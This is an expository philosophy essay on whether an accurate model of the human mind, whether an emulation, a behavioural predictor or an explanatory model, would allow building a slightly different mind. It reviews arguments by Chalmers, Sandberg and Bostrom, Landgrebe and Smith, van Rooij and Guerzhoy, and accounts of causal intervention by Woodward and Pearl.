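# Whether an accurate model of the human mind would make it possible to build a slightly different one

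## The argument and the terms it depends on

The claim that an accurate model of the human mind would make it possible to build a slightly different one belongs to the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence. It applies ordinary engineering reasoning to minds. Someone who has the full working drawings of a bridge can design a longer bridge, and someone who has the code of a program can write a new version of it. If a mind also has parts that work in regular ways, then a good enough account of those parts ought to let someone change a part and build a mind that nobody has ever had. The argument depends heavily on what counts as a model and what counts as a slight difference.

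Most writers on the subject approach the mind through the brain. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal along a branch called an axon. A synapse is a site where one neuron passes signals to another. A connectome is a complete map of the synapses in a nervous system, showing which neuron connects to which. A neural network is a group of neurons connected by synapses, although in computing the phrase usually means an artificial neural network, a program made of simple numerical units whose connections change in strength during training. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026), and trillions of synapses, according to Jain and Lichtman's *From Pixels to Minds* (2026). Nobody has built a working model of the whole brain, and the Allen Institute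 estimates that one is a few decades away.

### The argument in steps

No standard text sets out the argument. The version below is a reconstruction from works on brain emulation, cognitive modelling and AI, several of which contain part of it.

1. Researchers can obtain an accurate model of the human mind.
2. The model shows what would follow if someone changed one of its parts.
3. Engineers can build or run the changed model.
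4. Running the changed model yields a mind.

Therefore people can build a variant mind, that is, a mind that differs in some respect from the one they modelled.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman came close to this argument in 1963, in a passage quoted in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI researchers work on the hypothesis that human thinking is information processing, that science can eventually explain these processes completely, and that a digital computer can carry out any process so explained. This needs only a small extension to cover a process that resembles the explained one without matching it. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith makes a shorter, related argument in *A failure of logic*, a reply to a critic. He reasons that a good theory plus the technology to implement it would let us build an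 agent with a mind. The theory is good and improving, he says, and the technology will arrive within fifty years, so we will be able to build such an agent within fifty years. He adds that he never meant this as a proof. His original paper collected considerations that make the conclusion likely, and he used the deductive form as a concession to the critic.

The closest published argument is the "emulation argument" in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). Its premises are that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts; that we will have the capacity to emulate this machine; and that if we emulate it, there will be AI, meaning artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. It concludes that there will be AI unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers sorts opponents by the premise they reject.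 J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computational machine could ever emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block held that even a successful emulation might have no mind. The objections of Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose also apply to the claim that researchers can obtain the model, and that of Searle and Block applies to the claim that running it yields a mind. But the emulation argument has no equivalent of step 2, because it ends with a copy, and a person can make a copy without knowing what any alteration to it would do.

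### Some different mind, or a chosen one

The phrase "build a variant mind" can express a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that someone could build a mind that differs in some way from the one they modelled. The strong conclusion is that someone could choose the differences beforehand, such as a better memory or less fear, and design a mind that has them.

Parents create new minds without a model of the mind and with almost no choice about what those minds are like. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but that it is not obviously an "extendible method", his term for a method that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He is nearly as doubtful about brain emulation, because beyond a certain point, better emulation does not produce more intelligence. He says people might be able to make emulated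 brains more intelligent by modifying them, but the gain would then come from the modification, and emulation would only supply the brain to be modified.

The weak conclusion needs very little of step 2. A person with a running model could alter it at random, discard the versions that break, and keep one that works. Even a failed attempt at copying a brain might be enough. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap for copying brains into software, distinguishes several levels of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning capacity. The activity of an "individual" emulation also resembles that of one particular brain more than that of any other. Suppose that a team tries to copy somebody and reaches the generic level but not the individual one. If running the result yields a mind at all, the team has made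 somebody new by accident. The strong conclusion needs more of step 2, because a designer with a target has to know which alteration leads to it, or else rely on luck or a very long search.

### Three kinds of model

A chess program can illustrate the differences between kinds of model. Suppose a programmer wants to model a rival's program. She might study thousands of its games until she can forecast its move in any position. She would then have a behavioural predictor, a model that gives the right outputs for given inputs without describing the processes in between. She might instead copy the program's machine code, the numbers that the processor executes, and run the copy on another computer. The copy plays the same moves because it goes through the same steps, so it is an emulation, a model that reproduces a system's internal processes closely enough for its behaviour to follow from them.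 Or she might get the source code with its comments, where one routine is labelled "king safety" and a certain line sets the value of a bishop. This is an explanatory model, which describes what each part does so that a reader can work out the effect of changing it.

Now she wants a version that assigns bishops a higher value. Her forecasts contain no bishop value to raise, so she could only guess how the new version would play. The machine code contains the value somewhere, and she can change numbers until the play shifts, though a change might crash the program first. If she has the commented source, she can make the change by editing one line.

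Sandberg and Bostrom put the gap between matching outputs and matching processes into symbols. Let a system S have a state x(t) at time t. It takes an input I, moves to its next state by a rule f, and produces an output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system T has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. T simulates S if, starting from a matching state, it produces the same outputs as S for the same series of inputs, within some tolerance. T emulates S if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A behavioural predictor has to match only O, and its F may be nothing like f. An explanatory model would need a division of f into components and an account of what each contributes. Neither definition requires these, so T can simulate or emulate S perfectly without anyone having such an account.

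Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that the strict definition is too demanding for brains. Even a system of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. They suggest a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the noise in the brain. The model then follows a course that the original could have taken, even if it did not.

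Writers use these terms loosely. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport describes a spectrum from systems that compute the same function by any means to systems that use the same algorithm and pass through the same internal states. Chalmers asks only for enough internal detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Max Schons, who led a recent report on the state of brain emulation, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators because they replicate some human behaviour, but that they process information with a different architecture from the brain's. By that description, a language model is much closer to a predictor of human behaviour than to an emulation of a person.

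The confusion that matters most to the argument is mistaking an emulation for an explanatory model. Sandberg and Bostrom treat knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals as logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. They say researchers could learn every component of the brain and every interaction without gaining any insight into how these produce intelligence. Whole brain emulation, the proposal to copy a brain by scanning its structure and simulating its parts, would therefore not have to wait for a complete theory of the mind, though they grant that deciding which data matter would take some functional understanding. For anyone hoping to design a mind to order, however, this separation leaves a gap in the argument between step 1 and step 2.

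### What "slightly different" can mean

A difference can be slight because few parts are altered or because the resulting mind is only slightly different. A difference that is slight in the first sense may not be slight in the second. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, which shows that a very small disturbance can, in the right circumstances, change behaviour. The effect can be even larger in a chess program, where reversing the sign of one number may make the program play to lose.

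Scale separation, as Sandberg and Bostrom call it, offers some protection against this. When processes run at sizes or speeds that are orders of magnitude apart, the larger process can become insensitive to the details of the smaller. For example, the logic operations in a computer do not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so nobody can predict its large eddies without simulating the small ones. Whole brain emulation depends on the brain having a cut-off of this kind somewhere above the level of atoms. If it does, changes below the cut-off do not affect the mind. But a designer would work above the cut-off, on the parts that do affect the mind, and scale separation does not limit the effects of a small change there.

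Similar behaviour does not imply similar structure either. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort and insertion sort, which arrange a list in the same order by different procedures. Brains, computers, water pipes or a crowd of people could carry out either procedure. Two systems can therefore behave identically, or nearly identically, with hardly a part in common. Likewise, a modest change to a person, such as removing a single belief, might require changes all over the brain if the brain stores that belief in a scattered way.

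Calling a mind different also requires saying what it differs from. Rapaport points out that there is no generic brain, so a fully detailed model would have to be of a particular person's, while human-level cognition covers a range. A variant could differ from the person modelled and still fall within that range, or it could fall outside it, which is what people usually mean by a new kind of mind. Knowing how much the variant differs from that one person is little help in deciding which has happened.

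### The argument as a conditional

Without step 1, the remaining steps support a conditional claim that if someone had an accurate model of the human mind, they could build a variant. Denying that such a model is possible does not refute this claim. Landgrebe and Smith, whose book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* Rapaport criticises, argue that nobody can model the human neurocognitive system accurately. If they are right, nobody will build a variant mind this way, but it may still be true that an accurate model would have been enough, just as "With the key, she could open the door" can be true even if the key is lost.

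"Can" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues accuse the field of AI of moving from the claim that thought can in theory be explained as computation to the claim that recreating it is feasible in practice. If an accurate model of the mind is possible only in principle, the argument shows only that a variant is possible in principle.

If an accurate model makes it possible to build variants, then anyone who cannot build them does not yet have an accurate model. This contrapositive looks like a test of understanding, and Jain and Lichtman propose similar tests for neural circuits. An investigator who understands a circuit should be able to simulate its activity, predict the effects of silencing certain neurons or cutting certain connections, and generate realistic new connectomes from the rules of wiring. These abilities correspond closely to steps 1 to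 3. But the new connectomes only have to be indistinguishable from biological ones, statistically and perhaps functionally, so success would support the weak conclusion and leave the strong one open.

van Rooij and colleagues would object to any such test for human cognition. They give the name "makeism" to the belief that building cognition is sufficient for explaining it, a belief that some of its holders strengthen by adding that building is also necessary. The addition amounts to something very like the contrapositive: no building, no explanation. In their view engineers cannot feasibly remake human cognition at all, and cognitive scientists can still make theoretical progress by using the concepts of computation to state and constrain their theories.

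They have a point, since people can fail to build things for reasons unrelated to their models. Astronomers can calculate how a heavier Jupiter would affect the other planets, but they cannot make one. A laboratory might have a complete emulation of a brain but no computer large enough to run it; the Allen Institute suggests that a human emulation would occupy roughly an entire data centre. Or the laboratory might run the emulation and get no mind, in which case step 4 is wrong. The contrapositive is reliable only if someone has the means to build and run whatever the model describes, and running it yields a mind.

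Even with those things granted, the argument does not hold for a behavioural predictor. A model could predict one woman's behaviour perfectly without providing any way to make someone slightly different from her, so a failure to make variants is no evidence that the predictions are poor. For the purposes of his argument, however, Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. By that measure, a predictor that runs and responds as a human would is already intelligent, and altering it could produce another intelligent system. That system might not be a variant of the woman, because the predictor's parts may not correspond to anything in her.

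For an emulation, the contrapositive holds, or very nearly holds, in its weak form. The owner of a running emulation can always change something, so she would fail to get a variant only if every change broke it. That is hard to believe of a system modelled on brains, which survive ageing and minor injury. The contrapositive does not hold in its strong form, because an emulation may be flawless even if its owner has no idea what her edits will produce.

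An explanatory model satisfies the strong form almost by definition, since a model explains a part only if its user can work out the effect of changing that part. However, the difference the designer wants may be one that no arrangement of the parts can produce, in which case a good model will only show that it is impossible. A model can also explain a good deal while being too coarse to run. A textbook account of memory, for example, may correctly describe what each region of the brain contributes, but an engineer could not run it. The strong conclusion therefore requires a model that is both detailed enough to run as an emulation and explanatory enough to guide changes.

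## Whether a mind can be modelled accurately at all

The argument assumes that researchers can obtain an accurate model of the human mind. The most sweeping denial of this is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) by Jobst Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They hold that no mathematics can capture a system like the brain. Van Rooij and colleagues make a narrower objection. They grant for the sake of argument that some program thinks as people do, but they argue that nobody could find it by studying human behaviour, because the search would take too long.

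### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith direct their argument at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Their argument, slightly shortened, is as follows.

- A1. An AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
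- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The neurocognitive system is the brain and central nervous system, considered as the source of human intelligence. Premises B1 to B3 are the ones that count against step 1. A reader who rejects A2 and expects engineers to build AGI by a method not based on the brain still has to answer B1 to B3.

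Landgrebe and Smith think that complex systems such as the brain obey the laws of physics but are too complex for anyone to use those laws to predict what they will do. They say that getting around this difficulty would take a greater discovery than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus. They compare an AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They extend the argument to animals, saying that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general abilities of a crow.

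In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) lists the seven features that define a "complex" system in the technical sense used here. Such a system gains and loses parts over time, and even kinds of part. Its parts play different roles, as different molecules do in a cell. All four basic physical forces usually act in it at once. It has a reliable supply of energy, so it does not generally settle into equilibrium. The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic and non-ergodic.

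A system is ergodic if following one example of it for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many examples at once. For instance, one die thrown six thousand times will show about a thousand sixes, and so will six thousand dice thrown once. Suppose instead that a great many gamblers each start with £100 and toss a coin a hundred times. Heads raises a gambler's money by 50 per cent, and tails cuts it by 40 per cent. The expected holding grows by 5 per cent a toss and ends at about £13,000, but a few enormous winners hold most of the money. The typical gambler, who tosses fifty heads and fifty tails, finishes with about 50 pence. This gamble is not ergodic, and the average over the crowd is a very bad guide to how any one gambler will do. Landgrebe and Smith, quoted by Rapaport, describe non-ergodic systems as those that cannot be modelled by averaging over space and time without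 losing information.

Landgrebe and Smith also call complex systems non-Markovian, which means that a system's behaviour depends on more than the one or two steps before it. Snakes and ladders is Markovian, because a player's next square depends only on her present square and the throw of the die. In a conversation, which is non-Markovian, a remark may answer something said an hour ago. They conclude that stochastic models, which use probabilities to describe how a system behaves, cannot predict complex systems.

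Both features cause more trouble for a behavioural predictor than for an emulation. A statistician who has only a record of what somebody said and did must cope with misleading averages and long histories. But a remark made an hour ago affects the conversation now because it left a trace in somebody's brain, and that trace is part of the brain's present state. The rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), which Sandberg and Bostrom use to define emulation, is Markovian in form, but it can describe a system with a long memory if x includes the memory. An emulation of one person also doesn't depend on averages over many people. The other features are harder to handle this way. For example, if a brain keeps changing which parts it has, the list of variables in x has to change too, and the modeller needs rules for those changes.

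### Impossible, or impossible so far

Rapaport splits premise B2 into two claims. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems. The "Logical Cannot" is that no such method can ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the Logical Cannot and explicitly assert it, but Rapaport thinks they support only the Epistemic Cannot. Mathematicians usually prove that no method can do something by assuming that one exists and deriving a contradiction. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem led to a proof of this kind, which shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem to show what they mean by mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book.

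Rapaport also points out how often Landgrebe and Smith hedge. They write of "existing" forms of mathematics and "known" types of model, and they concede that mathematicians will discover new types. But they add that leaders in the field have ruled out the revolution that would be needed, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and observes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, though their descendants invented it. He also disputes a smaller claim, that there are three types of computable logic. He names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university have studied for some forty years, and suggests that Landgrebe and Smith may have missed other possibilities too.

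They answer Rapaport that the limit lies in human mathematical ability, which probably has a biological basis and can describe only regularities. This conjecture about people might be true, but it is a different kind of claim from the mathematical impossibility they promise in the book.

Premise B2 also comes close to being true by definition. In a passage Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith characterise complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. If that is what "complex" means, B2 is trivial and the argument depends on B3. Someone then has to show that the brain is complex in this sense, which the seven features are meant to establish. Simon is not convinced that the brain has them all, since researchers still dispute how much chaos there is in a healthy brain. Landgrebe and Smith have since said that any one of the seven is enough, but that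 makes B2 much harder to believe. A double pendulum (one rod hung from the end of another) is chaotic, yet physics students routinely simulate it, although the simulation soon stops matching any particular pendulum.

### Imperfect models and other routes

Landgrebe and Smith define AI as the application of mathematics to modelling, primarily, the functions of the human brain. Rapaport focuses on the word "functions". He takes AI to be the study of how much of cognition (such as reasoning, perception, learning and understanding language) a computer can carry out, and a computer might carry out the same functions by means unlike the brain's. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly without understanding feathers. Rapaport says that modelling the central nervous system is not the goal, and that nobody has shown its neural structure to be essential.

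This may defend the possibility of AGI, but it gives less support to the argument about variant minds. Nobody could use an aeroplane to design a slightly different bird, because an aeroplane is not a model of a bird. Likewise, a machine that reasoned in a thoroughly unhuman way might have a new mind, but its makers would have built it without an accurate model of the human mind.

Rapaport's reply about imperfect models is more useful here. Human-level intelligence covers a range, and a model that is wrong in many details may still fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith say that inexact predictions are not good enough for an AGI that has to act in natural environments, and Rapaport asks whether humans make exact predictions there. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability of mathematical proof, whereas he thinks the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents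 than human drivers do. Following the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, he also says that a model has to leave things out to be useful. For example, tracking every atom of gas in a balloon would give the balloonist vastly more information but would not help them fly better.

Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can model a complex system at any level of exactness, so their argument doesn't depend on requiring a perfect model. Their example is a foraging parrot that solves a problem it has never met before. Their position is stronger than the claim that no model is perfect, but it is also easier to challenge, because meteorologists already model hurricanes. Simon suggests that these models, despite their faults, are the best tools anyone has for coping with hurricanes.

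Simon also points out that "emulation" can mean either copying a particular system or producing another system of the same type. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. If the brain is complex in all seven ways, that may mean only that nobody can copy a particular brain exactly.

An emulation that drifted away from its original would disappoint somebody who hoped to live on in a computer, but a team that wanted a variant mind could accept it if it stayed recognisably human. If the team wanted a particular difference, it would have to separate the effects of its own change from changes that would have happened anyway. It might run many copies with the alteration and many without, and compare the two groups.

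Landgrebe and Smith could still claim that nothing will think like a human unless it has the seven features itself. Simon sees no clear reason why digital systems should lack them. His examples are Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules, and artificial neural networks during training. He adds that even if no digital system has the features, neural organoids do. These are programmable assemblies of living nerve cells. Landgrebe and Smith say of the digital examples that a computer can produce output resembling that of a complex system without becoming one, but a model may only need to produce such output.

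Landgrebe and Smith's forecasts about language have held up poorly. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they say that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, although he thinks it understands nothing. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs merely compute the most likely continuation of a text and that nothing has changed. They may be right about understanding, but premise B1 is about emulating behaviour, and they had expected this behaviour to be out of reach. A revised edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), has a chapter on simulation and uploading, and its publisher describes the core argument as unchanged.

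### The brain as a machine

Chalmers bases his emulation argument on the opposite view, that the brain, like every other organ of the body, appears to be a machine. He argues that we will be able to emulate it because simulations can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough is a way of emulating the machine. He adds that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. He expects the emulation "before long", by which he means within centuries.

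Landgrebe and Smith want a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of the whole system. Chalmers needs only the laws that govern the smallest parts and a computer that can apply them repeatedly, so nobody has to know beforehand what the whole will do. Since Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey physical laws, they need to explain where such a simulation would go wrong. Their best answer is that errors grow, and Rapaport quotes their claim that even an approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. That is a serious obstacle to reproducing one person's future behaviour, but a much smaller one to producing a human-like system.

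The microphysical argument supports only the claim that a brain can be modelled in principle. A human brain contains something like 10^26 atoms, and no foreseeable computer could track them all. To argue that people will actually be able to build such a model, Chalmers has to rely on progress in biology and on the hope that a model can leave out most of the atomic detail and still behave as a brain does.

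Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue against treating the brain as a machine. The theorem implies that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical sentence unproved. Lucas argued that, for any given machine, a human can see the truth of the sentence it cannot prove, so no machine equals a human mind. Critics commonly reply that the human can see this only if she knows that the machine's system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a mind. Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Dreyfus denied that people think by following explicit rules. Landgrebe and Smith agree with him that only a tiny fraction of mental activity produces logically formulated thoughts, but they claim to base their own case on the mathematics of complex systems, whereas he relied on Martin Heidegger's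 philosophy. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, nevertheless finds elements of the Lucas and Penrose argument in Landgrebe and Smith's.

Chalmers thinks that all of these objections fail, but he also has a reply that does not depend on refuting them. His conclusion does not require an AI to be a computer. If the brain uses the quantum processes that Penrose describes, engineers could build artificial systems that use them too. If it uses processes below the level of explicit rules, as Dreyfus believed, artificial systems can also use those, as neural networks do. He says the main remaining resistance comes from people who deny that the brain is wholly mechanical, a view that fits most naturally with Descartes's doctrine that mind and matter are separate substances.

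The reply works well against Penrose and Dreyfus, because Penrose allows that the brain is some sort of mechanism and Dreyfus's view is compatible with that. It works less well against Lucas, because if humans surpass every possible machine, adding new ingredients to the machine will not help. It also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants variant minds, because a device that depends on special physical processes would be more like an organ grown in a laboratory than a program. Its makers might well be able to build a different one, but they could not save a copy, change a number and run it again.

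Landgrebe and Smith would object even to the laboratory organ, because they think engineers need a mathematical model that predicts a thing's behaviour before they can build it to specification. Rapaport answers that people built steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves give as an example of something nobody can fully analyse.

### Learning a mind from its behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues assume for their proof that cognition is a form of computation. If so, some algorithm produces exactly the behaviour that people do, namely the one people are running. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to find this algorithm or a rough equivalent. She can use any present or future machine-learning method, and her data are free of error and bias. The data consist of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it, drawn from a distribution D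 of human behaviour.

Her problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to use these samples to find a program no longer than some limit K that computes an algorithm A satisfying

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of a random guess. The number n measures how long a description of a situation can be, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's program therefore only has to beat guessing by a small but detectable amount. Ingenia herself only has to succeed with a probability δ(n) that meets the same condition as ε(n).

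The proof is meant to show that even this is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that in the worst cases every method for solving an NP-hard problem takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of n. If the time doubles with each extra symbol, a description of 300 symbols requires more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

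The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Guerzhoy (2024) restates in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. A solver receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of noughts and ones and y is a single nought or one. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to decide which. Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could treat x as a situation and y as the behaviour, and run her method on the samples. If a perfect short program existed, her method would have a fair chance of returning a program that beat guessing. If none existed, the returned program would do no better than a coin toss. The solver could tell the cases apart by testing the returned program on fresh samples, repeating the process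 a few times in case of bad luck. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which theorists believe is impossible.

Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. In the informal account, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but the reduction needs a learning method that works on any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Ingenia needs a method that works on people, and such a method might fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess, which excludes most of the distributions that the proof allows. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle hard because puzzles of that type can be hard. He says the proof establishes only that some functions are too hard to learn, which theorists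 have known since the 1980s.

He shows that something in the proof must be wrong by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step still goes through, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but programs have done so since 2012. It would also show that no program can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

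A theorem of this sort needs a large family of distributions for another reason too. If D is fixed and some program generates it, then a method that simply prints that program solves the problem immediately. This counts as a solution even though nobody knows which program to print, because complexity theory measures how long a method takes to run and ignores how hard it is to think of the method.

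Guerzhoy considers how the proof might be repaired. Its defenders could argue that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary because people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones designed to hide their workings. He answers that people have small working memories and do complicated calculations on paper. Learning may become easy if the data include what they write down, but without it the problem may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key that is never revealed. A repaired proof would also have to define "human-like" exactly and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. A method that would be hopeless on arbitrary data can do well on data that suit its bias, as the networks that first mastered ImageNet did.

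Van Rooij and her co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. The closest they come is to emphasise that D is not wholly arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy points out that this condition still allows distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language research, van Rooij presented the result more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy's objection seems correct, and it leaves the question open. He says he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody has proved otherwise.

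Even a flawless version of the theorem would apply only to models inferred from behaviour. Ingenia sees situations and responses but never looks inside anybody's head. A team that scans a brain gets its information from the parts and their connections, so it does not have to search through every short program for one that fits the behaviour. The team may have other difficulties, such as learning from recordings how each kind of neuron responds, but those are different problems with different data. Van Rooij and colleagues say in the body of their paper that they mean the project of building AGI through machine learning, but in their abstract they claim much more broadly that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable.

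Learning from behaviour has another drawback for anyone who wants to build a variant mind. Ingenia can sample the behaviour only of people who exist, so even a perfect learning method would have no data about the mind she wanted to build.

### What success would do to the conditional

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, but only about the mathematics that people know today, then nobody has an accurate model of the mind or is about to get one. This does not affect the conditional claim that anyone who had such a model could build a variant. If they are right that the model is logically impossible, the claim resembles "If there were a largest prime number, someone could write it down". On the standard account, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true whatever comes after it. The claim would then be true but worthless, because it would be equally true that someone with an accurate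 model could not build a variant. Landgrebe and Smith do not undermine the link between modelling and building, however, since they think engineering depends on a predictive model.

Lucas's argument would have much the same effect, since it would rule out every mechanical model of the mind. Penrose's would still leave open whether an accurate model would make it possible to build a slightly different mind. But a correct physical description of the mind might be impossible to run on an ordinary computer, in which case the builder would need hardware that used the right processes. Dreyfus's objection would require only that the model work by something other than explicit rules.

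If Chalmers is right, the human mind can be modelled accurately, at least by an emulation. An emulation would be enough to make some variant of the mind, but not a specific one chosen in advance.

A sound version of van Rooij and her colleagues' theorem would not rule out that someone who obtained an emulation by another route could use it to build a slightly different mind. It would also leave open what would follow if somebody gave Ingenia the program she was looking for. But that program would only have to respond roughly as people do, so it might be no more than a behavioural predictor.

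## What a model must contain before it can be used to change anything

If Dr. Ingenia ever found her program, she could use it to forecast what people do in any situation. But she might still be unable to predict what they would do if their memories were twice as good, or if they felt no fear. Step 2 of the argument requires predictions about changed people, and whether a model can provide them depends on what it contains besides correct forecasts.

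### Explanation and "what if" questions

For the philosopher James Woodward, answers of this kind are what make something an explanation. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that a good explanation does more than show that an outcome was to be expected. It also shows how the outcome would have changed under different conditions, so people can use it to answer "what if things had been different" questions. One of his examples is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists can derive its strength at any point:

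E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here λ is the charge on each metre of wire, r is the distance from the wire, and ε₀ is a constant of nature. We can see from this formula that doubling the distance would halve the field, and doubling the wire's charge would double it.

Woodward was opposing an older account, the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel set out most fully in 1965. As Woodward describes it in *Explanation*, this model treats an explanation as a sound deductive argument with a law of nature as an essential premise. In a well-known counterexample, the height of a flagpole can be deduced from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. But the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but removing the shadow with a floodlight leaves the pole as tall as before. Similarly, a forecast of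 what a person will do may be correct every time without showing how to change what they do.

The floodlight and the saw are both interventions, changes made from outside to one part of a system while the rest is left to respond. Some philosophers, including Peter Menzies and Huw Price in 1993, tried to define causes in terms of agents' free actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* rejects free action as an inadequate basis for such a theory and favors interventions, which need no agent. For example, a neurologist can learn much the same from a small stroke that destroys one patch of cortex as from a surgeon's cut.

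Woodward also requires the rules in an explanation to be invariant, meaning that they still hold when somebody intervenes. Invariance is a matter of degree. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, but only until the weight is heavy enough to damage the spring. Rules about minds probably have limits too. A rule that correctly links fear to caution in ordinary people might fail in somebody whose fear an engineer has removed, and the risk grows the more a modified mind differs from the minds the data came from.

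### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he and Dana Mackenzie call seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an everyday example of each. A doctor who asks what a symptom reveals about a disease is asking about an observation. Somebody with a headache who asks whether an aspirin would cure it is asking about an intervention. If she takes the aspirin, recovers, and then wonders whether the aspirin was responsible, she is asking about a counterfactual, that is, about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. In symbols, the three levels are:

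- observation: P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x is found;
- intervention: P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets X to x;
- counterfactual: P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened in fact.

Pearl's "do" describes an experiment, and *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) compares it to a randomised controlled trial, which assigns treatment at random. To calculate the effect of setting a variable X to a chosen value, Pearl uses a structural causal model, which has a rule for each variable that determines its value from other variables and background chance. The calculation replaces the rule for X with the chosen value and leaves every other rule unchanged.

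Even in very simple cases, a model can be right at the first level and wrong at the second. Suppose a woman keeps a diary for years. On half of the nights she worries and lies awake, and on the other half she is calm and sleeps. In one model of her, her worrying is random, and it keeps her awake. In another, her lying awake is random, and it makes her worry. Both models fit the diary perfectly, and in both P(awake | calm) is 0. Now suppose she takes a drug that stops her worrying. In the first model, P(awake | do(calm)) is also 0, so she sleeps every night. In the second it is ½, so she still lies awake on half of the nights, even though she is calm. More years of diary entries would not help anyone choose between the models.

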